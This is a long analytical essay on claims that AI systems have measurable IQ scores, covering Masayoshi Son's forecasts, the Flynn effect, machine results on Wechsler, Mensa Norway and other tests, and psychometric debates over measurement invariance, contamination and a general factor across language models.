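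Even some of the human scores in these accounts are too high for the IQ scale. The 205 given to Leonardo, who died almost four centuries before the first intelligence test, would mark one person in about 780 billion, and demographers estimate that roughly 117 billion people have ever been born. Son's slides give Einstein 190, a score reached by one person in a billion, while Fierce Network's coverage of the Barcelona speech gave him 160, which is one in 30,000. IBTimes UK's *SoftBank wants to kick-start 'singularity', create AI with IQ of 10,000* repeats a claim that the highest human score on record is between 250 and 300. The old quotient method can produce such scores, since it gives 250 to a four-year-old who performs like an average ten-year-old, but they can't represent a rank among living people.

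It is unclear where the 10,000 came from. Son's slides list 30 billion cells in the human brain and show the number of transistors on a chip growing a millionfold, from 3 billion in 2010 to 3 quadrillion in 2040. The chip would then have 100,000 transistors for each brain cell. An IQ of 10,000 is 100 times the average. The slides include no rule for converting the first ratio into the second, so the forecast lacks the same conversion as Marr's.

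Journalists soon restated the score as a multiple of the average human IQ. *Computers Will Be Smarter Than People In 30 Years, SoftBank CEO Says* (Pressman, 2017) described the Barcelona forecast as 1,000 times that average, which would be an IQ of 100,000. Son repeated the figure of 10,000 in Riyadh that October. *AI Will Have IQ of 10,000 in About 30 Years* (Liao, 2017) reports that he put a genius's IQ at 200 there.

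Son himself later changed the unit. In October 2023 he said that AI would be ten times as intelligent as all of humanity by 2030 (Taylor, 2023, *Softbank’s CEO says you’ll end up like a mindless goldfish*). That comparison requires adding up people's intelligence, but two people with an IQ of 100 don't make one with an IQ of 200. In June 2024 he told shareholders that AI would be one to ten times smarter than humans by 2030 and 10,000 times smarter by 2035 (AI News, 2024). In the Reuters report in The Star, *SoftBank CEO talks up artificial super intelligence ambitions* (2024), superintelligence would exceed "human capabilities" by a factor of 10,000. Daniel (2024), in *SoftBank’s billionaire CEO says he was put on Earth*, compares it with "a human" in the headline and with the most intelligent person on the planet in the text.

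The forecast changed from an IQ of 10,000, which is 100 times the average score, to 10,000 times the average, which would be an IQ of a million. The prediction grew a hundredfold, and its deadline moved up by about twelve years. To go from ten times human intelligence in 2030 to 10,000 times in 2035, AI would have to become four times smarter every year.

Son may not have meant "10,000 times smarter" as a statement about IQ. Stevens would have allowed for that. He accepted the sone scale of loudness as a ratio scale because its makers had asked listeners to judge how many times louder one tone was than another. Researchers could in principle ask judges how many times smarter one answer is than another, and check whether the judgments agree. Son cites no such exercise. Wallstreetcn's *软银CEO孙正义最新访谈* reports that when the host of a Blackstone podcast reminded Son of the factor of 10,000, he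 replied that AI would become a thousand times smarter however one defined it, although the size of any multiple depends on the definition.

Son's recent statements depend less on multiples. SoftBank's *Message from Our CEO* (2025) defines superintelligence as AI that surpasses the human brain. *Leading ASI's Four Key Areas to Become the No. 1 Platform Provider* (Son, 2026) adds that cognitive ability alone should not define it. Income Magazine's *Şeful SoftBank spune că următorul model OpenAI este proiectat de inteligenţa artificială* summarises an interview from the same month, in which he said he expected superintelligence within two years. He said that his earlier figure of ten years had been deliberately conservative and that he had privately thought of four. He also predicted that AI would surpass humans in 70 to 80 percent of fields. That percentage is legitimate because a count of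 fields has a true zero, although someone would have to decide which fields to list. He added that in many of them AI could be ten times better than an average person, which again requires a scale of ability with a true zero.

### When human scores rose

Human IQ scores have risen by about 3 points a decade, a trend called the Flynn effect, which shows that scores can rise without a matching rise in intelligence.

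The gains were very uneven. Flynn compared successive Wechsler tests and found that between 1947 and 2002 American children gained about 24 points on Similarities, which asks what two things have in common, but only 2 to 4 points on vocabulary, arithmetic and general knowledge. Vocabulary is among the subtests most closely tied to the general factor, *g*, so if *g* had risen by more than a standard deviation, vocabulary should have risen with it. A meta-analysis by Jan te Nijenhuis and Henk van der Flier (2013) found that, across many tests, gains tended to be smaller on the subtests most closely tied to *g*.

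Flynn's explanation was that schooling and modern work taught people the habit of sorting the world into abstract categories, which the tests reward. Asked what a dog and a rabbit have in common, a child in 1900 might have said that you use dogs to hunt rabbits, but the answer that earns marks is that both are mammals. Other researchers credit better nutrition and health, which could have raised general ability as well. The uneven pattern therefore does not show that *g* stood still, only that the overall score exaggerates any rise in it.

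A group's average IQ can easily rise without any change in *g*. Suppose a group improves by one standard deviation on two of the seven subtests, through practice or schooling, and stays the same on the other five. Its average total rises by 6 scaled points. Since the totals have a standard deviation of about 16, that adds nearly 6 points to the group's average IQ. At the rate in the 2014 claim, computers would take almost four years to gain as much.

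A constant growth rate gives implausible scores when extended into the past. At 0.3 points a year, the average American of 1925 would score 70 on today's norms. That is the usual threshold for intellectual disability, so half the population would have fallen below it. The average would reach zero around 1692, five years after Newton published the *Principia*, and be negative before that. A compound rate of 0.3 percent a year avoids negative scores, but the average adult of Newton's day would still have an IQ of 37, a level at which people now need daily support.

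## What have machines scored on IQ tests made for people?

Marr gave computers an IQ of 100 without naming a test, but by 2014 programmers had been giving computers IQ questions for fifty years. In the 1960s Thomas Evans wrote a program that solved picture analogies, in which the solver works out how one shape turns into another and applies the same change to a third. Depending on the version, it did slightly worse than the median American ninth-grader or slightly better than the median twelfth-grader, according to *Measuring an Artificial Intelligence System's Performance on a Verbal IQ Test* (Ohlsson, Sloan and colleagues, 2015). Machine IQs published since then range from 6 to 177, and the choice of test explains more of the variation than the date does.

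### Programs written for the tests

Sanghi and Dowe, two computer scientists at Monash University in Australia, wrote a program of about 960 lines and gave it twelve IQ tests from books and websites (*A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests*, 2003). The program searches each question for keywords. If it finds "number" and "sequence", for example, it checks whether the terms grow by a fixed amount, multiply by a fixed amount or follow some other common pattern, then calculates the next one. For questions about missing parts of words, it tries every entry in a word list.

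The program averaged 96, close to the human average of 100, but with a lot of help. Sanghi and Dowe retyped most of the questions in a form it could read. They listed nine common types of question and had not yet programmed it to handle six of them, including number grids, codes and pictures. When the program could not read a multiple-choice question, they gave it the average mark for guessing, such as a quarter of a mark for four options.

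The program's scores ranged from 59 to 112.5. Eight of the twelve tests were by the psychologist Hans Eysenck, and the program averaged 105.5 on those but only 78 on the other four. It did well on tests heavy in arithmetic and patterns and badly on tests of language and general knowledge. A different mix of tests could therefore have placed the program above average or well below it. Ohlsson and colleagues doubt that the publishers had normed all the tests carefully.

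The program had no general ability, and Sanghi and Dowe presented its success as evidence that IQ tests are easy to automate. Eight years later Douglas Detterman, the editor of the journal *Intelligence*, offered to have experts devise new tests that would give a computer an actual IQ score, and doubted that anyone would take up the challenge soon. Dowe and Hernandez-Orallo (2012), in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, replied that the 2003 program had already met it. Their reply is only partly fair, because Detterman wanted new tests, and Sanghi and Dowe had studied the usual question types before writing their code.

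Specialised programs soon scored much higher. Gizmag reported an IQ of 150 for a program that Claes Strannegård and colleagues at the University of Gothenburg had built for number sequences and visual patterns. Similar programs at the time generally scored below 100.

### A database takes a test for four-year-olds

Ohlsson and colleagues gave the verbal part of a professional test, the Wechsler scale for children aged four to seven, to ConceptNet 4, a system that was not designed for it. ConceptNet 4, developed at MIT, is a database of common-sense statements collected from web users, such as "a fawn is a deer." The researchers wrote fewer than 500 lines of code to turn each question into a list of concepts and pick the database's best match. Ohlsson, a psychologist, marked the answers using the official guide.

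ConceptNet scored 100 by the norms for four-year-olds, 88 by those for five-year-olds and 72 by those for seven-year-olds, with the same answers each time. The growth rate of a machine's IQ on a children's test therefore depends on whether the tester raises the machine's assumed age each year. If the tester did, an unchanged database would lose 28 points in three years, or more than 9 a year.

The result also depended on which subtests counted. The rules let an examiner combine three of the five verbal subtests, within limits. Judged as a four-year-old, ConceptNet scored at the 79th percentile with its best three subtests and the 21st with its worst three, a difference of about 24 IQ points. It did well on questions about what two things have in common and poorly on questions about why people do things. It answered "used for box" to a practice question about why we put on sunscreen in summer.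 It ranked "dog" first when given three clues to the word "lion", the last of which described a big yellowish-brown cat.

The team also tested releases of the database from 2010 and 2012. The newer one had about 5 percent more concepts, but its scaled score on one subtest fell from 19 to 13, a drop of two standard deviations. A small change to a program can evidently shift a score more than years of growth at the supposed rate would. Ohlsson and colleagues warn that the test doesn't show that ConceptNet has a four-year-old's verbal abilities.

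### A special scale for search engines

Feng Liu and Yong Shi, two researchers in Beijing, thought that human IQ tests were unsuitable for machines and designed a scale for both. Liu and Shi (2015), in *Quantitative Analysis of Whether Machine Intelligence Can Surpass Human Intelligence*, describe 15 subtests, each marked from 0 to 100. Twenty psychologists chose the weights. The score is the weighted sum

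IQ = Σ Fᵢ × Wᵢ

where Fᵢ is the mark on a subtest and Wᵢ its weight. Taking in questions as text, sound or pictures counts for 10 percent, knowledge for 15, "innovation" for 65 and giving answers in different forms for 10. The innovation questions include making up a story about a rainbow, a panda and a hunter, and working out where a man is if his pen floats when he lets go of it.

The result is a percentage of the available marks, so 100 is a perfect score. Unlike an ordinary IQ, it is not adjusted for age. Six-year-olds scored 55.5, twelve-year-olds 84.5 and eighteen-year-olds 97.

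Google scored highest of the 50 search engines tested in 2014, with 26.5 points out of 100, and the lowest scored 6. Google got all 10 points for taking in questions, 13.5 of the 15 for knowledge and 3 of the 10 for giving answers. None of the search engines got any of the 65 points for innovation, and without those the highest possible score was 35.

The human figures are doubtful. Liu and Shi say they tested 50 people in each age group, but all 45 human subtest marks they print are multiples of 25. That would almost never happen if each mark were an average over 50 people. Their companion paper, *A Study on Artificial Intelligence IQ and Standard Intelligent Model* (2015), mentions three human subjects, which fits the marks better.

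The companion paper also gives a relative score, calculated from the average and spread of all the scores. It uses one point per standard deviation, where an ordinary IQ uses 15. On the usual IQ scale, Google's 26.5 becomes about 110, because nearly all the others in the comparison were search engines.

The team tested again from February 2016. *Intelligence Quotient and Intelligence Grade of Artificial Intelligence* (Liu, Shi and Liu, 2017) gives Google a score of 47.28 and Apple's assistant Siri 23.94, and describes the work as still in progress. Siri has no 2014 score, so its growth rate can't be calculated. Four search engines appear in both lists, and the table projects each one's score forward to 97, the score for eighteen-year-olds.

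| Search engine | 2014 | 2016 | Points a year | Percent a year | Years from 2016 to 97, linear | Years from 2016 to 97, compound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 26.5 | 47.28 | 10.4 | 34 | 4.8 | 2.5 |
| Bing | 13.5 | 31.98 | 9.2 | 54 | 7.0 | 2.6 |
| Sogou | 22 | 32.25 | 5.1 | 21 | 12.6 | 5.8 |
| Baidu | 23.5 | 32.92 | 4.7 | 18 | 13.6 | 6.4 |

From the same two rounds of testing, a forecaster in 2016 could have predicted that Google would match an eighteen-year-old in 2018, assuming compound growth, or around the end of 2020, assuming linear growth. For Baidu, the dates would have been 2022 and 2029. Google's projected score for 2025 is 640 with compound growth and 141 with linear growth, both above the scale's maximum of 100.

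The two rounds also used slightly different tests. Under the 2014 rules, each correct answer added a multiple of 0.25 to the total, so scores of 47.28 and 23.94 would have been impossible. The team must have changed the number of questions, the marking or the weights, so the growth rates reflect both improvement and a change of test. Google's innovation mark probably did rise, because a score above 35 requires some marks for innovation unless the weights changed a great deal.

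The 2014 projection starts from Marr's score of 100. In the dozen or so years around 2014, testers gave computers 96 on a mix of popular tests, 150 on number and pattern puzzles, 100 when scored as a four-year-old, and 26.5 on the Beijing scale. Marr's figure falls within that range, but the range is so wide that almost any other figure would too.

### Language models on the Wechsler adult test

Language models, which learn to predict text from very large collections of it, can take questions in ordinary English. Galatzer-Levy, Munday and colleagues (2024), in *The Cognitive Capabilities of Generative AI*, gave ten models the fourth edition of the Wechsler adult test. The team, most of whom worked at Google, typed out the instructions and questions, and two clinical psychologists marked the replies against the norms for people aged 25 to 29.

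The team could not calculate a full-scale IQ for any model. That score requires tests of processing speed, in which people scan and copy symbols against the clock, and they found no fair way to give models these tests. They also left out a task that involves handling blocks. They reported three separate indexes, each scaled like an IQ. Seven of the ten models appear here.

| Model | Verbal comprehension | Working memory | Perceptual reasoning |
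|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Nano | 89 | 95 | text only |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 143 | 139 | text only |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 136 | 150 | 50 |
| GPT-4o | 141 | 150 | 58 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 114 | 139 | 50 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 138 | 150 | 50 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 145 | 145 | 81 |

GPT-4o outscored more than 99 percent of people on tasks with words and numbers but fewer than 1 percent on tasks with pictures. Among the people whose scores set the test's norms, only about one in 500 had a verbal score that far above their perceptual score.

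Newer models did not always do better. GPT-3.5 Turbo beat both its successors on the verbal index. Size mattered more, since the weakest model, Gemini Nano, was small enough to run on a phone. It still got the top mark for general knowledge, though its vocabulary score was at the 2nd percentile.

The working-memory scores are near the top of what the test can record. In one task, the examiner reads out strings of up to nine digits for the person to repeat. All ten models repeated the nine-digit string, as do 17.5 percent of people in their late twenties. The models had the digits in front of them as text, which Galatzer-Levy and colleagues acknowledge was an advantage. On perceptual reasoning, three models scored 50 with almost the lowest possible marks, so the index couldn't have recorded a much weaker performance.

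In a follow-up, *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid these limits by writing 428 new questions modelled on the Wechsler test, with strings of up to 1,600 digits. They tested six Gemini models on the set and called it the Artificial Intelligence Quotient benchmark, but its scores are percentages of correct answers and aren't scaled to human norms.

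| Subtest | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing a string of digits | 39% | 89% | 100% |
| Balancing scales, described in words | 46% | 90% | 97% |
| Balancing scales, shown in pictures | 31% | 69% | 97% |
| Completing a visual pattern | 29% | 62% | 80% |
| Spotting what is missing from a picture | 53% | 63% | 80% |

The pattern puzzles resemble the matrix questions on which most 2024 models had scored at the bottom of the human range. Each puzzle has five options, so guessing would get 20 percent right. Gemini 1.5 Flash did little better, while Gemini 3.1 Pro got four out of five right.

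Galatzer-Levy and colleagues conclude that models' ability to make sense of pictures has barely improved and that improving it may require a different design. Their results only partly support this. The score for spotting missing parts was flat for the first three models, then rose from 53 to 80 percent over the next three. On the balancing problems, models did far worse with pictures than with words until the last two models, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did equally well with both. Much of the unevenness in models' abilities disappeared within two years.

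They also fitted a statistical model to all the answers, allowing for the difficulty of each question. The odds of a correct answer were 52 times higher for Gemini 3.1 Pro than for Gemini 1.5 Flash. Percentage growth is meaningful for odds, though not for IQ points, but this growth applies only to these questions and can't continue for long because scores on several subtests have already reached 100 percent. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues expect that the benchmark will fail to show differences between future models.

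### The TrackingAI scores

Most news stories about the IQ of AI draw on one website, TrackingAI, where the journalist Maxim Lott repeatedly tests the leading chatbots. He mainly uses Mensa Norway's free online test, which has 35 picture puzzles. He shows the puzzles to models that accept images and gives the others written descriptions.

In September 2024 OpenAI's o1, one of the first models trained to reason step by step before answering, got 25 of the 35 right. The Deep Dive's *OpenAI’s Latest Chatbot Aces IQ Test* described it in its headline as "Now Smarter than 9 out of 10 People". On this one test, a computer had reached the 90th percentile more than a year before the projection's deadline at the end of 2025. The gain was sudden, since according to the article earlier models had made little progress since the start of that year.

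The Mensa puzzles are public, so models may have been trained on them. Lott therefore wrote a second set and kept it offline. Scores on the two tests can differ widely. CryptoSlate's *OpenAI’s o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test* reported that o3, OpenAI's next major reasoning model, scored 136 on the Mensa test in April 2025 and 116 on the offline one. About 99 percent of people would score below 136, and about 86 percent would score below 116.

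Whether a model received text or images made an even bigger difference. Mr Branding (2025), a blog, reposted TrackingAI's Mensa scores that June, including scores for text and image versions of seven models.

| Model | Puzzles described in text | Puzzles shown as images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 133 | 86 | 47 |
| Gemini Pro | 124 | 96 | 28 |
| Claude 4 Opus | 118 | 80 | 38 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 118 | 97 | 21 |
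| Grok 3 Think | 111 | 62 | 49 |
| o1-pro | 102 | 79 | 23 |
| GPT-4o | 91 | 63 | 28 |

People take this test by looking at it. All seven models scored below the human average when tested the same way in mid-2025. A written description leaves less for a model to work out, because whoever writes it has already picked out the shapes and their positions.

The scores are also noisy. A chart in Voronoi's *Comparing the IQ of AI Models* (2025), published eight days before the blog post, put Claude 4 Sonnet at 127, and Electronics360 (2025) still listed that score in July. The blog post put it at 118, and the nine-point difference equals six years of growth at 1.5 points a year.

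The newest scores come from secondhand reports. Analytics Vidhya's *IQ of AI* gives GPT-5.2 Pro, which OpenAI released in December 2025, a Mensa score of 147. Pulse's *The Smartest AI Models of 2026* (2026) lists Grok-4.20 Expert Mode and the image version of GPT 5.4 Pro as tied for the lead in April 2026 at 145. Pulse calls this a massive leap from a top score of 135 in 2025, but it overlooks the 147 and the two-point drop since December.

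Less evidence is available for the offline test. AIgazine reports that Grok-4 Expert Mode scored 126 on a "brand-new" version and 136 on the Mensa test, a gap half the size of o3's. In another post, AIgazine announced the first offline result at Mensa level, the 98th percentile.

This table puts the main results in order. "Unpublished" means that the testers or publishers keep the questions private.

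| Date | System | Test | Questions | Input | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Sanghi and Dowe's program | Twelve popular tests | Public | Retyped text | 59 to 112.5 |
| 2015 | ConceptNet 4 | Wechsler verbal test for children | Unpublished | Text, converted by code | 100 at age four, 72 at seven |
| 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Wechsler adult, verbal | Unpublished | Text | 145 |
| 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Wechsler adult, perceptual | Unpublished | Image | 81 |
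| Sept 2024 | o1 | Mensa Norway | Public | Text | about 119 |
| April 2025 | o3 | Mensa Norway | Public | Text | 136 |
| April 2025 | o3 | TrackingAI offline | Unpublished | Text | 116 |
| June 2025 | Claude 4 Sonnet | Mensa Norway | Public | Image | 97 |
| Nov 2025 or later | Grok-4 Expert Mode | New TrackingAI offline | Unpublished | Not stated | 126 |
| Dec 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | Mensa Norway | Public | Not stated | 147 |
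| April 2026 | GPT 5.4 Pro | Mensa Norway | Public | Image | 145 |

The figure for o1 is the score that matches "9 out of 10 people". Each date is that of the report or the model's release.

### Points gained per year

Of these tests, only Mensa Norway and the Wechsler adult test allow a fair calculation of points gained per year. Lott has repeated the Mensa Norway test many times, and two successive Anthropic models took the Wechsler test under the same conditions. Those models were Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released three and a half months later. The two offline scores, 116 and 126, come from different sets of questions, so they can't be used to calculate a rate.

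| Test and input | First score | Second score | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mensa Norway, text | 119 (Sept 2024) | 136 (April 2025) | 29 |
| Mensa Norway, best score | 136 (April 2025) | 147 (Dec 2025) | 17 |
| Mensa Norway, best score | 147 (Dec 2025) | 145 (April 2026) | −6 |
| Mensa Norway, images | 97 (June 2025) | 145 (April 2026) | 58 |
| Wechsler, perceptual | 50 (March 2024) | 81 (June 2024) | 106 |
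| Wechsler, verbal | 138 (March 2024) | 145 (June 2024) | 24 |
| Wechsler, working memory | 150 (March 2024) | 145 (June 2024) | −17 |

None of these rates is near 1.5 points a year, and the positive ones are 11 to 71 times as high. The rates also differ greatly, even for the same two models over the same few months.

The individual figures are rough, because over such short periods a few questions answered differently can change a yearly rate by ten points or more. The best score among a couple of dozen models is also partly luck, since the top model probably scored above its usual level. The rise on images is the most reliable of the Mensa rates, because 48 points is far more than the nine-point noise in these scores.

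The Mensa series cannot measure growth after December 2025, because a model far better at such puzzles might score no higher. The test's website gives people scores only between 85 and 145, so the leading models in April 2026 were at the top of its range, and TrackingAI must have extended the scale to reach 147.

A LessWrong post, *What AI scores while we can still keep score*, gets past this limit by using mathematics contests. It works out how rare a result is among the roughly 4.1 million Americans born in a given year and converts that rarity into an IQ. About one in 600 qualifies for the AIME, a second-round contest, which corresponds to an IQ of 144. According to the post, o1 reached that level in 2024. In July 2026 two Chinese systems achieved perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which the post equates with an IQ of 177.

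That is a gain of 33 points in about two years, but "Math IQ" isn't equivalent to a test score. Most of the 4.1 million never enter a contest, yet the formula counts them as unable to succeed in one. A perfect paper is also the highest possible Olympiad result, so this scale, too, can't show further improvement.

The 2014 projection for 2025 started computers at an IQ of 100 and added 1.5 points a year, which gives 115.5 for April 2025. That month, o3 scored 116 on TrackingAI's offline test, almost exactly as projected, and 136 on the public one. Two months later, it scored 86 on the public test when it was given the puzzles as images.

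## Does an IQ score mean the same for a machine as for a person?

An IQ score is useful because it predicts how someone will do on tasks outside the test. A writer who calls a machine smarter than 90 percent of Americans because of its IQ relies on the same prediction. The reasoning has four steps:

1. An IQ test samples a small number of tasks.
2. Among people, scores on those tasks correlate with performance on many others.
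3. A person with a high score therefore probably has wide ability.
4. A machine with the same score therefore probably has wide ability too.

A century of research on people supports the first three steps. Besold and Hernández-Orallo examine a bold version of the fourth, which assumes that a program able to solve human intelligence problems has human-level intelligence. Even the modest version depends on the correlations in step 2 holding among machines, which research on people can't establish.

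### Why the human correlations may not carry over

Dowe and Hernandez-Orallo objected to the fourth step in 2012. Psychologists infer the general factor, *g*, from the scores of many people, and machines had no comparable population. Machines do whatever their programmers can make them do, so an "average machine" has no clear meaning. A programmer could even write a program that fails the questions people find easy and solves the ones they find hard.

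Using the human figures for how closely each task follows *g* would probably not solve this problem. That approach assumes that a specialised program can manage only the tasks that follow *g* weakly, so success on the others would indicate real intelligence. But Dowe and Hernandez-Orallo point out that simple programs could already complete number series, which follow *g* closely in people. The same programs could not read the distorted letters that websites use to keep out bots, though people read them almost without thinking.

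They also count arithmetic among the tasks that correlate weakly with *g*, but this is doubtful. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) cites an analysis of the Wechsler adult test in which arithmetic correlated with *g* more strongly than any other subtest did. If that is right, the pocket calculator also supports Dowe and Hernandez-Orallo's argument, although a calculator does only the last step of a Wechsler word problem.

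Hernández-Orallo had earlier tried to design a test whose difficulty ratings did not depend on how hard people found the questions. He built letter series and rated each one by the length of the shortest program that would generate it. People's results correlated strongly with their IQ scores, which suggested that the test measured something similar. But the 960-line program that had averaged 96 on popular IQ tests could score slightly better than people on this test. A test can therefore be mathematically well defined and correlate with IQ in people, yet still be a poor measure of a machine's wider ability.

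IQ tests also leave out abilities that nearly everyone has, since a question that everybody answers correctly doesn't distinguish between people. An examiner can assume that an adult with an IQ of 120 recognises their own kitchen and remembers what happened this morning, but can't assume this of a machine with the same score.

The format of a test can also make a score too low. *On the universality of cognitive tests* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2013) gives the example of the physicist Stephen Hawking, whose limited speech and movement would have held him back on a conventional intelligence test. Similarly, a model that does badly on picture puzzles may have poor vision rather than poor reasoning.

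### Measurement invariance

Psychologists face a milder version of this problem when they compare people who speak different languages or grew up in different cultures. Before comparing the scores, they check for measurement invariance, the condition that a test measures the same trait in the same way in both groups. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) gives a formal definition:

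F(x | w, v) = F(x | w)

Here x is the test score, w is the trait, v is the group, and F is the distribution of scores. The equation means that test-takers with the same level of the trait have the same distribution of scores, whichever group they belong to.

On one memory task in the Wechsler test, a person needs an unusually good memory to repeat nine digits, but a language model can simply copy them because they are in its input text. Equal scores on this task therefore don't indicate equal ability.

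To test for invariance, researchers estimate how answers depend on the trait, once in a sample of people and once in a sample of models, as *Position* (2025) explains. If the two sets of estimates differ significantly, they reject invariance. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) requires this check of anyone who compares the average scores of people and models and attributes the difference to the trait.

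Human personality questionnaires have repeatedly failed such checks. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports that three models given a standard questionnaire tended to agree both with statements and with their opposites, which distorted scores by up to 1.5 points on the answer scale. Their answers looked consistent on a common measure of reliability, but did not group into five traits as people's answers do. In other research, translating a question changed models' scores by 5 to 20 percent.

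These failures are weaker evidence against IQ tests. A model can agree with everything on a personality questionnaire because the questions have no correct answers, but it can't do that on a picture puzzle with only one correct answer. The *workflow* paper also notes that a poor fit may mean the questionnaire doesn't suit models, rather than that they lack the trait. Researchers still have to check for invariance before relying on it.

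*M3GIA* (2024) tested people in six languages, fitted a factor model to their answers, and used that model to score AI systems, with the human average set at 100. Each task was therefore weighted by how well it reflects general ability in people. Dowe and Hernandez-Orallo had warned against applying a human model to machines in this way. The scores look like IQs, but they are comparable with human scores only if the tasks relate to general ability in the same way among machines.

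### Contamination and altered puzzles

A reasoning test works only if its questions are new to the person taking it, which is why publishers keep IQ questions secret. A language model's training data may include the questions or close copies of them. This is called contamination, and it lets a model answer from memory.

Outsiders cannot easily measure how much of a test appeared in a model's training data, because companies rarely publish that data. Earlier exposure to the questions could explain why OpenAI's o3 scored 20 points lower on Maxim Lott's private test than on the public Mensa Norway test, but the private test could also be harder.

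Researchers can check whether a model has memorised answers by changing a question in a way that shouldn't affect a person who understands it. For example, a child who can work out how many apples Anna has left can do the same for Maria. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, cites several studies in which rephrasing questions, or changing the names in arithmetic problems, drastically shifted models' scores.

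The best-known experiment of this kind concerned analogies. In 2023 Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 solved several kinds of analogy as well as university students or better. For example, the solver is told that "a b c d" becomes "a b c e" and has to change "i j k l" in the same way. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell (2024) then gave people and three GPT models similar problems with a shuffled alphabet, which they supplied with each problem. In other versions they replaced the letters with symbols. People did about as well as before, but the models did worse.

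Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models' skill at analogies was less general than people's. Webb and his colleagues replied that the models had trouble counting positions in an unfamiliar alphabet, which is a separate skill. When they let GPT-4 write and run code to do the counting, it performed at about the human level. This is a reasonable defence of the models' ability to draw analogies, but the scores still aren't comparable if the shuffled problems measure analogy in people and counting in models.

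Those models are now several generations old, and newer ones make fewer errors. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review, reports that top reasoning models such as o3 reached human-level accuracy but often relied on "shortcut" rules that the test's designers had not intended. Suppose a puzzle asks the solver to keep the largest shape, which is also the darkest in every example. A model that keeps the darkest shape gets full marks until someone changes the colours. Researchers can't detect this from accuracy alone, so they also have to ask the model for its rule or vary the puzzle.

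Contamination and shortcuts don't explain all the progress, though. Gemini models also made large gains on new pattern puzzles that Galatzer-Levy and colleagues wrote, and memorised answers are unlikely to explain those gains.

### A general factor across models

Dowe and Hernandez-Orallo's objection that machines don't form a population is weaker today, because thousands of language models have taken the same benchmarks. Ilić and Gignac downloaded results for 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. They removed near-duplicates and compared the remaining 591 on 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialist knowledge. Every pair of tests correlated positively, and the average correlation was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for mental tests in people.

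Researchers compute a general factor for models the same way they do for people. They give each test a loading, chosen so that the products of pairs of loadings best match the correlations between the tests. Suppose three tests have pairwise correlations of 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56. Loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 reproduce them exactly, since 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 and 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56.

A test's squared loading is the share of the differences in its scores that the factor accounts for. In this example, the factor accounts for (0.81 + 0.64 + 0.49) / 3, or 65 percent, of the differences overall. Ilić and Gignac's squared loadings add up to 7.87 across 12 tests, so their factor accounts for 65.6 percent, compared with the usual 40 to 50 percent in people.

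More recent studies also find one dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analyses widely used benchmarks, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) follows the factor over time, and *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) uses a leaderboard from July 2026.

| Study | Models | Tests | Share explained by the largest factor | Share after removing the trend over time |
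|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 65.6% | not calculated |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% | not calculated |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% | 77% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 74.5% | 59.6% |

The percentages are only roughly comparable. Zhu's percentages, for example, are shares of the variation that three factors explain together. Some of the 96 entries are also the same model at different settings. An older study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), found three factors (comprehension, language modelling and reasoning), but according to Zhu it covered only 29 models.

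A strong factor can arise without a single underlying ability. Children's shoe sizes correlate with their vocabularies because both increase with age, and benchmark scores may correlate because later models are better at everything. In Krakauer's data, release date accounts for 47 percent of the variation in scores on a test of school arithmetic and 72 percent on a test of graduate-level science. Even if the two tests had nothing else in common, this shared trend would produce a correlation of √0.47 × √0.72, or 0.58.

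Krakauer and Zhu therefore subtracted the score predicted from each model's release date and repeated the analysis on the remainder. The adjusted figures are fairer to compare with human ones, because IQ tests score people against others of the same age. Krakauer's factor still explains 77 percent, well above the usual human figure, so the trend over time accounts for only part of it, but his sample of 19 models is very small. In Zhu's larger sample, the drop's margin of error includes zero. Zhu also points out that newer models are better, so removing the trend also removes some real ability.

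Model size is another possible cause. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between a model's general factor score and its number of parameters, the values set during training. Kearns studied 19 reasoning tasks and found an average correlation of 0.64 between them, which fell to 0.48 after he controlled for size. He argues that the dominant factor in such studies is largely a stand-in for size.

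His own results suggest that the number of factors also depends partly on how researchers express the scores. In his simplest analysis, the largest factor explained 72 percent of the variation that the tasks shared. When he converted the percentage scores to a log-odds scale, that factor split into two of similar size, even in a version that ignored model size. Zhu tried a similar conversion on the newer leaderboard and it made the first factor more dominant, so the effect isn't consistent.

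Shared training data could also produce a general factor. Krakauer notes that language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text and that companies tune them to do well on known benchmarks. A company that gathers more and better text may raise its model's scores in history, law and medicine at once, without improving any ability common to all three. Godfrey Thomson raised much the same objection to Spearman's *g* in 1916. Ilić and Gignac accept that their factor may reflect achievement (what the models have learned) rather than intelligence.

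### Can one line rank both people and machines?

A general factor across models describes how models differ from each other, but the fourth step compares a machine with people. Suppose three models score 90, 110 and 130 on a verbal IQ test and 50, 60 and 70 on a picture test. The two tests correlate perfectly, and one factor explains all the differences between the models. But the best model outscores 98 percent of people on the verbal test and only 2 percent on the picture test. The verbal scores correctly predict which model does best on the picture test, but not that all three do worse on it than almost everyone.

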